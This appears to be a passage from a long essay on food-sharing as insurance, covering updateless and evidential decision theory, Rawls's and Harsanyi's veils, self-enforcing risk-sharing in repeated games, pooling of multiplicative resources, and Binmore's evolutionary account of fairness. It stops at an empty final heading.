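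Sharing can be the better policy even when the partner's predictions are imperfect. Suppose the partner, when lucky, shares only with someone they believe would share in return, and let q be the probability that the partner judges this correctly. A sharer gets √5 on lucky days and, with probability q, √5 on unlucky days, for an average of 1.118 × (1 + q). A keeper gets √10 on lucky days and, with probability 1 − q, fools the partner and gets √5 on unlucky days, for an average of 1.581 + 1.118 × (1 − q). Sharing is better when q is above 0.707, so the partner needs to be right about 71% of the time. That may well be possible between people who have known each other for years, but it is a lot to expect of a stranger.

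Similarity can also link two people's decisions. If the foragers think alike, each can treat their own decision as evidence of what the other would decide. With these payoffs the threshold is again 71%, but it now applies to the probability that the partner has the same policy. Evidential decision theory takes this link into account because it judges an act by what one would expect on learning that one had done it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a formal model of agents that reason this way. They are uncertain which policy they are running, so each choice gives them evidence about it. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what an act brings about, will object that keeping the food does not change the partner's policy. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that any control one has over an exact copy of oneself should fall sharply as the similarity weakens.

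Similarity alone does not give someone who is already rich a reason to give. If I am rich and give, I may learn that the poor person would have given too had our positions been reversed, but that does me no good now, so an evidential decision theorist who updates on being rich keeps the money. Besides a link to the other person's conduct, the rich person needs a reason to care about a situation that has not arisen. Updateless theory is meant to supply that reason.

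### How far back to go

Alexander's other complication is that the earlier self may already know its odds. Suppose one forager is more skilled and finds the day's 10 units nine times out of ten, and both foragers know this. Without sharing, the skilled forager averages 0.9 × √10, or 2.846, and the other averages 0.316. The skilled forager's earlier self would refuse an even split, which is worth only 2.236. But both would gain from a fixed split of 9 units to 1, which gives them 3 and 1. If neither yet knew who would be the skilled one, both would prefer the even split, since the 9-to-1 split is worth only 2 on average.

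The 9-to-1 split insures only against bad days, while the even split also insures against being unskilled. Anyone who says that fairness is what one's earlier self would have chosen therefore has to specify how early that self is.

Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a commentary on the essay, raises this problem for a later step in Alexander's argument, where he imagines powerful AIs in different universes agreeing to merge their values. They could weight each other's values by strength, or give the weak more weight because each of them might have been weak. In the second case, he thinks, they would maximize everyone's total utility, much as Harsanyi's observer would. The commentary replies that it is unclear which "game" counts as the one behind the veil. Some of these AIs may never have had any chance of being strong, and it is unclear whether they should count equally.

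Nesov's readers found the same dependence on prior expectations in the original problem. One of them imagined "No-mega", who pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. This matters little once Omega has appeared, since nobody has particular reason to expect No-mega. But it means that the earlier self's choice is only as definite as its probabilities, which was the point at issue between Rawls and Harsanyi.

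### Insurance sold too late

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, bases his objection to universal bargains on the fact that, if we go back far enough, there is no earlier self. He accepts that any reasonable agent will commit early to paying in muggings it might meet later. If the agent first thinks about the problem after the coin has fallen, however, it has simply been lucky, and he sees no benefit in undoing that luck. He compares this to a mugging that depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323. You may be unsure for a moment, but it is more sensible to work out the answer than to rush into a commitment while you are still in doubt.

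An agent cannot commit itself before it exists, so, as Armstrong writes, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late". Suppose Omega tells you that there was a 50% chance that someone with quite different values would have been born instead of you, and asks you to do something for that person's values. This bargain would not have been profitable to you at any point in your life.

This is a serious problem for Alexander's step, because so much of what Rawls's veil conceals is settled at birth. A healthy person of twenty does not know whether they will be ill at fifty, and can want health insurance for entirely selfish reasons. Someone born into a rich family never faced the prospect of being born into a poor one. They may once have been too young to know that they were rich, but an infant makes no plans that the later adult could be loyal to. Appealing to one's own earlier self can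 therefore support insurance against illness, unemployment and bad harvests, but not redistribution from people born lucky to people born unlucky.

An AI is in a somewhat better position, because its designer existed before it did. A comment under Dai's post proposes the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". Parents could play the same role for people. A couple who don't know which of their two children will prosper might well want the one who prospers to help the other. But this insurance is the parents', so the prosperous child has a reason to honour it only if they care about their parents' wishes or about their sibling.

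Armstrong lists several exceptions. One is a large network of agents who are committed to the universal bargain and enforce it. Because these agents penalize refusal, a selfish agent may do well to comply. He says that this does not affect his argument, and he is right, since fear of the other agents would motivate even someone who had never heard of an earlier self.

Another exception is for people who might be simulations. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating you, you may be the simulation when it asks you for $100, and your answer then decides whether the real you gets $10,000. If you care about the real you, paying is worthwhile when you think there is more than about a 1% chance that you are the simulation. The foragers' stakes are less lopsided. A lucky forager who gives loses 0.926 if the situation is real and secures 2.236 for their real self if it is a simulation, so they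 would need to put the chance above 29%. Nobody has grounds for thinking that a hungry neighbour is simulating them in such detail, so this reply works for very little besides Omega.

The remaining exception is people who care about what happens in other possible worlds. According to the LessWrong post *counterfactual trade*, agents might trade with people in situations that never arose because they care about those people, which makes some sense if one believes in a large multiverse. One reader objected that such people are figments of the imagination. Nesov had tried to rule out this exception by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in nearly all worlds.

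Even if we grant that the other worlds exist, a forager can have equal reason to share without caring about them. Suppose the lucky forager gives the welfare of their unlucky possible self a weight w, compared with 1 for their own. If the partner's predictions are perfect, giving is worthwhile when w × 2.236 exceeds 0.926, so w must be above 0.41. But the hungry partner also gains 2.236 from the gift, so a forager who gave the partner's welfare the same weight would share without thinking about possible worlds. Some people may find it easier to care about a possible version of themselves than about a neighbour, and for them thinking about possible worlds could make a difference. It doesn't help with accidents of birth, because there the possible person is somebody else.

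### Loyalty to one's past self

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), Elias Schmied tries to make updateless choice less strange by dropping the claim that it is rational. Schmied invites the reader to make a "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it refuses to pay a blackmailer who would have made the threat only if he expected payment. They also pay the driver who predicted that they would pay and therefore rescued them from a desert. They may admit that paying is now against their interests, but do it out of loyalty to their earlier self.

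Schmied acknowledges that keeping an earlier self's commitment can be fatal. He discusses a version of a problem by the philosopher William MacAskill, in which you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box will cover your home in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted you would take the right-hand one, and has otherwise left it empty. You can see the bomb. Your earlier self would have committed to the left-hand box, because that almost certainly avoids both the bomb and the glitter. In Schmied's telling, the committed person takes the left-hand box, in tears, and burns to death. He leaves open whether real people could keep such a commitment.

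People at least recognize loyalty as a motive, and it fits the lucky forager's position well. The forager can agree that eating alone would be better for them tonight and still feel that it would betray what they wanted this morning. But a promise to another person holds until that person releases you, and it is not obvious why you can't release yourself from a promise made only to yourself. On Schmied's account, the forager also owes it to their own past self to share, and the hungry partner merely benefits. And loyalty to a past self requires having one, so Armstrong's objection about birth still stands.

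### A veil that leaves existence alone

Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, treat existence differently. They consider justice between generations, where the rules people choose affect who will be born. Suppose the first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save so that a second generation exists and lives much better than the first. If the people behind the veil think their choice causes one outcome or the other, they can work out that they are the first generation, because the second generation's existence depends on the choice and their own does not. Being self-interested, they save nothing.

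Gustafsson and Mogensen suggest that the parties should instead treat their choice as evidence of which principles their society follows. On this "Evidential View", the choice causes nothing, so the parties can no longer infer that they belong to the first generation. If they choose saving, that is evidence that their society saves, and they may turn out to belong to the richer second generation. The parties must also follow evidential decision theory, because causal decision theorists would have no preference between principles that their choice did not affect.

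The Evidential View also helps if the parties know that they all belong to the same generation. They can't change whether earlier generations saved. But they assume that everyone, past and future, complies with whatever principles they choose, so their choosing to save is evidence that their ancestors saved too. This is the foragers' link through similarity, extended over centuries and guaranteed by the assumption of full compliance. A real generation has no such guarantee, and it can see what its ancestors saved from the roads and forests they left.

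The parties behind this veil are certain that they exist, but don't know which of the existing people they are. When chance determines who exists, they need a way to assign probabilities. Suppose that not saving gives the first generation a well-being of 5. Saving gives it 1, and creates an even chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and have 13. There are at least three ways to value saving.

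- Average each generation's well-being on the assumption that it exists. The first gets 1 and the second 13, so saving is worth 7.
- Treat the three possible positions as equally likely: first generation with a successor, first generation without one, and second generation. Saving is worth (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5.
- Take the average well-being in each outcome, and then average over the outcomes. With a second generation the average is 7 and without one it is 1, so saving is worth 4.

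Whether saving is better than, equal to or worse than not saving therefore depends on the method. Gustafsson and Mogensen argue for the last method, because each of the others can lead people, through a series of choices, to a plan that is worse for everyone whatever happens. In one of their examples, the first method leaves the first generation with 2 or 10, depending on chance, when another plan would have given it 3 or 11. The parties therefore choose the policy with the highest expected average well-being. Harsanyi's observer also maximizes an average, but Gustafsson and Mogensen had to decide how to treat people who may never exist, a question a forager planning the day does not face.

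### Where the two choices coincide

In the table, the foragers have square-root utility and there are 10 units of food a day. The person behind the veil chooses one rule for both foragers and has an equal chance of being either of them.

| Situation | What a forager's own earlier self wants | What a chooser behind the veil wants | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, and a contract binds both | Even split | Even split | Yes |
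| Fair coin, but each needs 8 units to survive the night | No sharing | No sharing | Yes |
| Fair coin, and the partner shares only with those they predict would share | To share, if the predictions are right more than 71% of the time | Even split | Above 71% |
| Fair coin, but the partner never shares | To keep the food | Even split | No |
| One forager is known to be lucky nine days in ten | An even split if unskilled; if skilled, no deal worth less than 2.846 | Even split | Only for the unskilled forager |
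| One forager is born with all the food and the other with none | No earlier self could have chosen | Even split | No |

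## Insurance that needs no enforcer

Even if the two foragers have no contract, cannot predict each other and feel no loyalty to what they wanted this morning, they may still split the food if they expect to meet again. The forager who was lucky today does not know who will be lucky tomorrow, so they are still in the position of an earlier self relative to every later day. If keeping the food tonight would lose them the partner's help later, sharing can be the better choice even for someone who cares only about the future.

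Economists call this a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choices day after day. The central result about such games, the folk theorem, applies when players can see what the others do, no round is known to be the last, and everyone cares enough about the future. Any outcome that gives each player more than they could secure alone can then be an equilibrium, because anyone who departs from it can expect to lose its benefits.

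The sharing would collapse if the foragers knew which day would be their last together. If that day were Friday, Friday's lucky forager would keep everything. Thursday's lucky forager would then have no future sharing to lose and would keep everything too, and so on back to the first day. They need not live forever, though. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) point out in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* that the foragers only need to believe the game may continue.

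### How patient the foragers must be

The discount factor, δ, is the weight a forager gives to tomorrow's utility compared with today's. If δ is 0.9, a unit of utility tomorrow counts as 0.9 now, and a unit the day after counts as 0.81. The foragers' rule is to split the food evenly every day, but never to share again if either of them keeps it. The threat to stop sharing is credible because once neither expects anything from the other, neither gains by giving.

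By keeping the food tonight, the lucky forager gains √10 − √5, or 0.926. From tomorrow on, they lose the difference between splitting and not splitting, which averages 2.236 − 1.581 = 0.655 a day. Those losses are worth 0.655 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals 0.655 × δ/(1 − δ). So the lucky forager shares if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.926/0.655 = √2

This means that δ must be at least 2 − √2, or about 0.586, which is not very demanding. If the foragers value all days equally and the partnership has probability δ of surviving to the next day, they can expect δ/(1 − δ) more days together, and they need only about 1.4.

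A footnote in a 1993 draft of *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) uses these same foragers, with square-root utility and a coin that gives one of them everything. With a discount factor of 0.5, the even split fails. Kocherlakota also proves that no self-enforcing arrangement can leave anyone worse off than not sharing at all, since anyone can always keep what they find. The foragers therefore have no stronger threat than ending all sharing.

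The threat may be less convincing after a breach, when both foragers would gain by starting again. Ligon and colleagues answer that the partners can resume sharing on the terms that are worst for the cheat. The cheat is then no better off than without sharing, and the partner has no reason to renegotiate because no better terms are available. In a larger group, members who can leave together and go on insuring one another have less to fear from expulsion. Bold objects in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that economists usually assume that a whole group can coordinate on sharing but that a few members who leave it cannot.

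### Smaller gifts

If the foragers can't sustain an even split, they can share less. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, worked out the best arrangement that two self-interested households with independent incomes can sustain without a contract. In their model, gifts depend only on what each household has earned that day. If full sharing is not self-enforcing, the better-off household gives as much as it can be relied on to give.

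Suppose the lucky forager gives t units. Weighing the cost tonight against the gains from later sharing, as before, yields the condition

√(10 − t) + [δ/(2 − δ)] × √t ≥ √10

When δ is 0.5, the largest gift that satisfies this condition for Kocherlakota's foragers is 3.6 units. The lucky one then eats 6.4 units and the unlucky one 3.6, so each has an average utility of 2.214. This achieves 97% of the gain from an even split. Even when δ is 0.3, they can sustain a gift of about 1.2 units, which achieves 68% of the gain because the first units of food add the most utility.

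With these utilities, if the unlucky forager finds nothing, the foragers can sustain some gift however impatient they are, because the first bit of food benefits someone with nothing to eat so much. If the unlucky forager finds 2 units and the lucky one 8, an even split needs a δ of at least 0.838, and below 0.667 they can sustain no gift. So sharing without a contract is easiest where bad luck is most severe, which is also where people need it most. It is harder if the foragers' luck is independent, as in Coate and Ravallion's model. If each has a separate, even chance of finding 10 units or nothing, then on half the days both succeed or both fail, and sharing doesn't help. An even split on the other days then needs a δ of at least 0.739.

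Anything that makes life alone more bearable also weakens the threat of exclusion. *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 1997) shows that private storage can leave everyone worse off, because a household with a full barn has less to fear from being excluded. A common store avoids this problem if those who break the agreement lose access to it. Social penalties strengthen the threat. In one of the paper's examples, adding a penalty worth 5% of the gains from full insurance raises households' actual gains by up to 30% of the gains from full insurance. Mild disapproval from neighbours can therefore make a large difference, although strictly speaking the neighbours are then enforcing the arrangement.

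### Luck that lasts

So far, each coin flip has been independent of the previous ones. Now let p be the persistence of luck, the probability that whoever is lucky today will be lucky again tomorrow. Independent flips of a fair coin give p = 0.5. A higher p could reflect a better hunting ground or an injury that takes weeks to heal.

Sharing gives each forager √5 every day. Keeping gives √10 on lucky days and nothing on the others. So a lucky forager prefers to share if lucky days, counting today, make up no more than √5/√10, or 70.7%, of the future as they weigh it. Call that fraction w. Today has a weight of 1 − δ and is certainly lucky. The rest of the future has a weight of δ. With probability p it starts with a lucky day, and the fraction of lucky days from then on is w again. Otherwise it starts with an unlucky day, and by symmetry the fraction is 1 − w. Therefore

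w = (1 − δ) + δ[p × w + (1 − p)(1 − w)]

Solving for w and requiring it to be at most 0.707 gives

δ ≥ 0.414/(1 − 0.586p)

| Persistence p | Average length of a run of luck | Smallest δ for an even split | Further days together the foragers must expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 days | 0.586 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 4 days | 0.739 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 0.876 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 0.986 | 71 |
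| 1 | Forever | None below 1 | No number is enough |

In every row with a finite run, the last column is 0.707 times the average run of luck, so the partnership must last for much of the time it takes luck to turn. With p at 0.9 and δ at 0.8, the foragers can also sustain a smaller gift of 2.8 units where an even split fails. As p approaches 1, the largest gift they can sustain shrinks to zero.

Before the first day, both foragers would agree to share even if a fair coin toss were about to make one of them lucky forever. The winner of that toss has no self-interested reason to keep the agreement, however much they care about the future. Repetition leads people to act on the prior choice only while their positions keep changing. It gives someone born rich who can expect to stay rich no reason to share.

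Most real luck lies in between. Foss, Shneer and colleagues (2014), in *Stochastic Stability of Monotone Economies in Regenerative Environments*, cite estimates from Indian villages in which the correlation between one year's farm income and the next is 0.61 to 0.77. For the foragers, that would mean a p of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, and they would need a δ of about 0.78 to 0.86 from one year to the next. Bell, Gersbach and Haller (2024), in *Mutual Insurance in the Village and Beyond*, doubt that villagers discount a year by more than 2.5%. That would make villagers patient enough. But few farmers lose a whole harvest as the unlucky forager does, and milder losses require more patience.

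A lasting difference in skill has a similar effect even when each day's luck is independent of the last. A forager who finds the food nine days out of ten will not agree to split it evenly, however patient they are, but a fixed split of 9 units to 1 can hold. Bell and colleagues show that if someone finds all the food on a fraction f of days, is to receive that same fraction of it every day, and has utility xᵃ, they need a δ of at least (1 − fᵃ)/(1 − f) to keep to the agreement. The skilled forager needs 0.513 and the unskilled one 0.760. The unskilled forager needs the higher δ because on a rare lucky day they must give away 9 of their 10 units.

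### Past luck and bargaining power

Under the best self-enforcing arrangements, what someone eats on a given day often depends on who received help earlier, which it would not under an agreement made behind the veil. Suppose there is a third kind of day, on which both foragers find 5 units, and all three kinds are equally likely. An even split now needs a δ of 0.68. If δ is only 0.6 and gifts depend on the day's food alone, the lucky forager can be relied on to give 3.6 units. The foragers can do slightly better if the lucky one gives 3.9 and the recipient gives back 1.1 on each day when both find 5, until the recipient is the lucky one. The promise of this return makes the larger gift worthwhile, but it also means that on those days one forager eats 6.1 units and the other 3.9, though both found the same amount.

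This looks like credit, except that when the debtor has a lucky day and the creditor an unlucky one, the foragers cancel the old debt and the former debtor becomes the lender. Ligon and colleagues explain that forgiveness helps because a household that still owed money could expect nothing back until it had paid its debt, so it would have little reason to give more.

The improvement for the foragers is tiny, but it can be large when sharing is hard to sustain. Ligon and colleagues' 1997 paper considers two households with logarithmic utility, each with a 10% chance of losing half its income in any period. With a discount factor of 0.92, gifts that ignore the past achieve 9% of the possible gain from insurance, loans with forgiveness achieve 65%, and the best arrangement achieves 89%. When incomes can take three levels, the best arrangement can require the poorer household to pay the richer.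 This can happen when one household gives generously in a very good year and then has a middling year while its partner has another bad one, because the partner's repayment can exceed the help it would otherwise get. An impartial observer with no knowledge of past debts would never choose such a transfer.

Bargaining power also matters. In the original two-outcome case, with δ at 0.9, the foragers can sustain any fixed daily split that gives each at least 3.03 units. As δ approaches 1, that minimum falls towards 2.5, the sure amount that each forager values as much as the coin toss. The folk theorem permits the even split that a chooser behind the veil would pick, but it also permits 6 to 4 and 7 to 3 if the foragers are patient enough. Binmore's theory tries to answer the separate question of which equilibrium people settle on.

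Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, finds that sufficiently patient people eventually share risk fully, while less patient people never do. But full sharing need not mean equal shares. Foss and colleagues note that the split patient partners settle on depends on where they started. A forager who drives a hard bargain on the first day can benefit from it forever. When partners are too impatient to share fully, the effect of the first bargain fades, and over time each can expect the same mixture of good and bad days.

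Being free to leave is also an advantage. Suppose δ is 0.5, and one forager can commit to sharing but the other cannot. Kocherlakota's draft shows that full insurance is then always possible if the forager who cannot commit gets a large enough share. Here that share is 5.6 units a day, which leaves 4.4 for the one who can commit. That forager still does much better than alone, but no one choosing behind the veil would want a rule that gives people less for being reliable.

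### Pooling and growth

Bell and colleagues find that full mutual insurance cannot be an equilibrium if either partner is risk-neutral, because that partner gains nothing from a steadier supply of food and would rather eat now. *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) offers a separate argument for sharing that doesn't assume anyone dislikes risk. It applies to resources that multiply, such as herds, seed or invested money.

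Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024), in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, illustrate the idea with a fair coin that multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. This is like a herd that grows by half in a good year and shrinks by 40% in a bad one. The average result after one year is a gain of 5%. But a good year and a bad year together multiply the herd by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long period a herd on its own shrinks by about 5% a year. The average across many herds still rises, because a few very lucky herders end up with enormous herds.

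Suppose two herders with independent luck combine their animals after each year and divide them equally. In half of all years, one does well and the other badly, and their combined herd grows by 5%. This reduces their long-run loss to 0.2% a year. Three herders who pool grow their herds by 1.6% a year, and the growth rate approaches 5% as the group gets larger. After a century, a typical lone herder has about half a percent of the original herd left, while a member of the group of three has nearly five times as many animals as at the start.

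In geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of this kind of growth, resources have an average growth rate μ and fluctuations of size σ. The resources of a person who doesn't pool grow in the long run at μ − σ²/2. If N people with independent luck keep pooling their resources and dividing them equally, the long-run rate is μ − σ²/(2N). Pooling leaves the average growth rate unchanged but reduces the loss from fluctuations.

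A herder who cares only about the average number of animals next year has no reason to pool, because expected growth is 5% with or without partners. Someone who maximizes long-run growth does have a reason, but in this setting makes the same choices as someone with logarithmic utility, who is risk-averse. The argument can still explain sharing among risk-neutral people through evolution, because lineages or groups that happen to pool will outgrow similar ones that don't, whatever their members prefer. Peters and Adamou connect this with geometric mean fitness, the measure biologists use for reproduction that multiplies over generations.

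Patience also matters. After a year in which one of two partners did well and the other badly, the successful one can have 1.5 times the original stake by leaving instead of 1.05 times by staying, a lead of 43%. But wealth grows more slowly alone, so the lead typically disappears after about seven years. A herder who looks only at the long run would stay, but one who needs a dowry next spring might leave.

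This argument does not apply to the foragers, because eating well today does not increase the food they find tomorrow. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) acknowledges the same limit for any setting where resources add up instead of multiplying, or where space or food caps growth. The herders' luck must also be at least partly independent, because pooling cannot protect them from a drought that hits every herd.

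Faster growth does not necessarily bring equality, either. Wand and colleagues simulated 4,096 agents on a grid who could buy insurance from their immediate neighbours at a price that suited both sides. All the agents profited, but lasting rich and poor neighbourhoods formed because the agents traded risks without sharing their wealth.

Members must also have similar prospects. In *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019), a member whose own growth rate is high enough stops contributing. Suppose one herder has better pasture, so that good and bad years multiply the herd by 2 and 0.8. That herd grows by 26% a year alone, but by only 16% if its owner pools with one of the ordinary herders. Yet both herders would have expected faster growth from pooling before they learned who would get the better pasture.

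## Binmore's account of how insurance became fairness

Patient foragers can sustain many different splits of their food without an enforcer, but they will quarrel every evening if each expects a different split. In his lecture *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore argues that fairness evolved to solve coordination problems like this, and that it grew out of abilities our ancestors already had for insuring one another against hunger.

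### One equilibrium out of many

One of Binmore's examples is a honeymoon couple in New York who lose each other in the crowd before they have agreed where to spend the evening. One prefers boxing and the other ballet, but each would rather be with the other than alone. Meeting at the boxing is an equilibrium, and so is meeting at the ballet. If they faced the same choice every day, they could also take turns. They can't choose among these plans by rationality alone, because each plan makes sense if the other person is following it.

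Binmore believes that our foraging ancestors had no leaders to decide for them and used fairness instead. He has in mind small problems that people usually solve without noticing, such as who goes through a door first, whose turn it is to wash up, or how much of a scarce dish each guest may take. A norm that chooses among equilibria can only pick arrangements that everyone already has a selfish reason to keep, so in Binmore's view fairness helps to balance power but cannot replace it.

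This explains why people need some norm, but letting the tallest person choose would also meet that need. Binmore makes the more ambitious claim that the norms people use resemble Rawls's veil, and he attributes the resemblance to insurance.

### From a hungry self to somebody else

When foragers make an insurance pact in the morning, each is as likely to be unlucky as lucky. Binmore calls this a "veil of uncertainty". To compare it with Rawls's veil, he names the foragers Adam and Eve and has them bargain as John and Oskar, who must pretend that either of them might turn out to be Adam or Eve. Rawls's veil differs only in that they must imagine being somebody else instead of a future self. Binmore infers that if evolution equipped people to insure one another, it also gave them much of the mental capacity they needed to use Rawls's veil.

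Binmore accepts that this step needs explaining, and he starts with the family. Natural selection favours animals that give some weight to their relatives' survival. A full cousin's survival gets about an eighth of the weight the animal gives its own. Someone deciding for a family therefore already adds up several people's interests, weighting each one. Someone planning for tomorrow does a similar sum over the people they might become, with probabilities as the weights. Binmore suggests that our ancestors merged the two sums, so that another person could take the place of one of their own future selves. He thinks this was a fairly small change, because people already want different things when they are hungry than when they are well fed.

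People later extended the arrangement to strangers, partly by mistake. People who deal only with relatives have no other model for dealing with an outsider who marries into the clan, so they treat the outsider as a relative. When people carry a habit over to a game it does not fit, selection usually works against it. Occasionally, though, the habit is also an equilibrium of the new game, which gives the group a ready-made way to coordinate.

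### Empathetic preferences and social indices

To bargain as John does, people must be able to say whether they would rather be one person in one situation or another person in another. Economists call preferences of this kind empathetic preferences. Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* gives an example from Binmore's books. Knowing that Eve is modest and that Adam likes apples and does not mind being naked, you might prefer being Eve in a fig leaf to being Adam eating an apple. You can have this preference without caring about either of them, just as a good salesman can imagine exactly what a customer wants and still overcharge them.

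Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a single rate of exchange between Adam's units of utility and Eve's can summarize someone's empathetic preferences. His own theory required this multiplier but could not determine its value. Binmore argues that culture determines it. He gives each person a positive number, called a social index, and only the ratio between two people's indices matters. The indices reflect kinship within the family, and outside it people acquire them by unconsciously copying those they admire.

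Binmore compares fairness to language. He argues that all fairness norms use the veil but apply different indices, just as all languages share a deep structure though people in France and Japan speak differently. Fairness can therefore be universal, in his view, even though societies disagree about what is fair. The varying indices also make the theory hard to test, because a suitable pair can make almost any division count as fair. The theory does predict that norms in every well-established society will respond in the same direction to changes in people's circumstances. In Le Pargneux's summary (*Contractualist Moral Cognition*, 2025), a person's index should rise with ability and need, and fall with effort and social status.

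### What enforcement changes

Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, sets out two rules for using the indices. Let x be a person's utility under an agreement, s their utility without one, and w their social index. For Ann and Bob, the utilitarian rule picks the agreement with the largest value of

x(Ann)/w(Ann) + x(Bob)/w(Bob)

The egalitarian rule picks the best agreement for which

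[x(Ann) − s(Ann)]/w(Ann) = [x(Bob) − s(Bob)]/w(Bob)

Each person's gain is proportional to their index. Binmore notes that psychologists who study how people share have arrived at much the same law, and that Aristotle had already equated justice with proportionality.

Suppose Ann and Bob have 10 units of food to divide, each has the foragers' square-root utility, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Ann's index is 2 and Bob's is 1.

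| Rule | Ann's food | Bob's food | Ann's utility ÷ 2 | Bob's utility ÷ 1 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2 | 8 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Egalitarian | 8 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

A high index hurts Ann under the utilitarian rule, because her utility is divided by it and so counts for less, but it helps her under the egalitarian rule, because she must gain twice as much as Bob. Ślepowroński states these effects the other way round, but Binmore's formulas imply the directions given here. If the indices were equal, both rules would split the food evenly.

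Which rule people end up with depends on enforcement. Behind the veil, each chooser has an even chance of becoming Ann or Bob, so the utilitarian split is worth 1.77 and the egalitarian one 1.41. If somebody will hold them to the deal, both choosers prefer the utilitarian split, as Harsanyi said. If nobody will, the chooser who turns out to be Ann when the veil lifts has only 0.71 and a reason to object. In a discussion that accompanies Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden explains that Binmore lets anyone who dislikes the result demand that the process start again. Another round is worth 1.77 to the person who has become Ann, so they demand one, and so will whoever becomes Ann the next time. A split can last only if being Ann and being Bob are equally good on the common scale, and the best such split gives Ann 8 units and Bob 2.

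Binmore can therefore accept Harsanyi's decision theory and still reach a conclusion close to Rawls's. Applying the maximin rule to people's gains divided by their indices also gives the egalitarian split. In Binmore's view, Rawls should have relied less on maximin and more on his own worry that people may be unable to keep a hard bargain. Harsanyi assumed that a "moral commitment" would make people honour the imagined deal, and Rawls assumed that a "natural duty" would, but Binmore thinks they both invented these means of enforcement.

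Two resolute or updateless choosers could keep the utilitarian split without an enforcer, because either would accept 2 units as Ann. Binmore doubts that evolution produced such people. He asks why the trait would be stable and points out that nearly everyone who plays the Prisoner's Dilemma for money stops cooperating after about ten rounds. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on whether people can bind themselves.

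It also depends on who counts as an enforcer, and Binmore's writings on this are hard to reconcile. In *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, Binmore (2001) argues that prehistoric foragers could escape punishment by walking away, so each pair had to police its own pact. In modern foraging bands, he says, ridicule and ostracism act as an outside enforcer, so the bands share in a roughly utilitarian way. In the lecture, however, he treats disapproval as one way players police themselves. In the example, Ann gets 2 units if gossip counts as outside enforcement and 8 if it does not. Perhaps a pair can treat the rest of the band as outsiders, while a whole band has nobody else to appeal to. But then modern foragers' meat sharing, which Binmore cites as evidence that the veil is innate, does not support his view that the original norms were egalitarian.

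### Power in the indices

The egalitarian rule measures each person's gain from what they would have without a deal, so it favours people who can get more on their own. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal indices, but Ann could find 1 unit by herself. The utilitarian rule still gives each of them 5 units, but the egalitarian rule gives Ann 7.2 and Bob 2.8.

Binmore expects the indices to become unequal. He argues that social evolution will change how people judge one another's worth until the egalitarian rule gives the same result as the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that two self-interested people would reach face to face. In this example, that deal gives Ann 6.25 units and Bob 3.75. In utility, Ann gains 1.5 from cooperating and Bob gains 1.94, so Ann's index must fall to about 77% of Bob's. This explains an odd remark in the lecture, that people will always think it fair for someone of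 high status to get a smaller share. Ann's share of the gains is smaller, but she still eats more than Bob because she started from a better position.

If the indices adjust fully, a fair division is what self-interested bargaining would have produced. Fairness makes a difference only when circumstances change faster than the indices do. Suppose a better hunting method doubles the food to 20 units, while Ann could still find only 1 alone. With the old indices, the fair division gives her 11.0 units, but a fresh bargain would give her 11.7. Until opinion changes and the indices adjust, Bob gets about 0.7 units a day more than he would under a fresh bargain.

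Rawls designed the veil to keep power out of the choice of principles, but Binmore lets power affect that choice through both the fallback and the indices. According to Ślepowroński, Mozaffar Qizilbash objects that this undermines the reason for having a veil, and Christoph Schmidt-Petri objects that an "egalitarian" outcome weighted in this way may have little to do with equality. The influence of power may not weaken the theory as a description of how people judge fairness, since people often regard familiar inequalities as fair.

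### Fairness as a tool for reform

Binmore also hopes that reformers will apply the original position to large social problems, as people already do to small ones. Ślepowroński argues that the theory undermines this aim even if its account of evolution is correct. Binmore repeatedly warns against assuming that what works in small, close-knit groups will work for a whole society, and he explains some generous behaviour in laboratories as a norm misfiring outside the setting it evolved for. A national tax system also differs greatly from the small settings, such as a shared meal, where people already use the original position.

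Ślepowroński also objects that Binmore never compares fairness with the alternatives. Prices coordinate millions of people who know nothing of one another's tastes. Hierarchies, laws and reputations also coordinate people, and in emergencies societies usually turn to a chain of command. Even if evolution gave us a feeling for fairness, that explains only why fairness seems a natural tool, and another tool might work better. Ślepowroński would keep fairness for local matters such as shared resources and leave larger tasks to markets and governments.

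Binmore could reply that he claims less than this. He says in the lecture that our sense of fairness did not evolve for use on the scale of a state, and he recommends it because people will not consent to reforms they consider unfair by their own customs. That is a good reason for reformers to consider fairness norms, but it does not show that those norms lead to good policies. A state can also enforce agreements, at least in part. Binmore's own argument implies that a government that reliably enforced fair decisions should follow the utilitarian rule, and he resists this conclusion only because officials have interests of their own.

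### Why not simply bargain?

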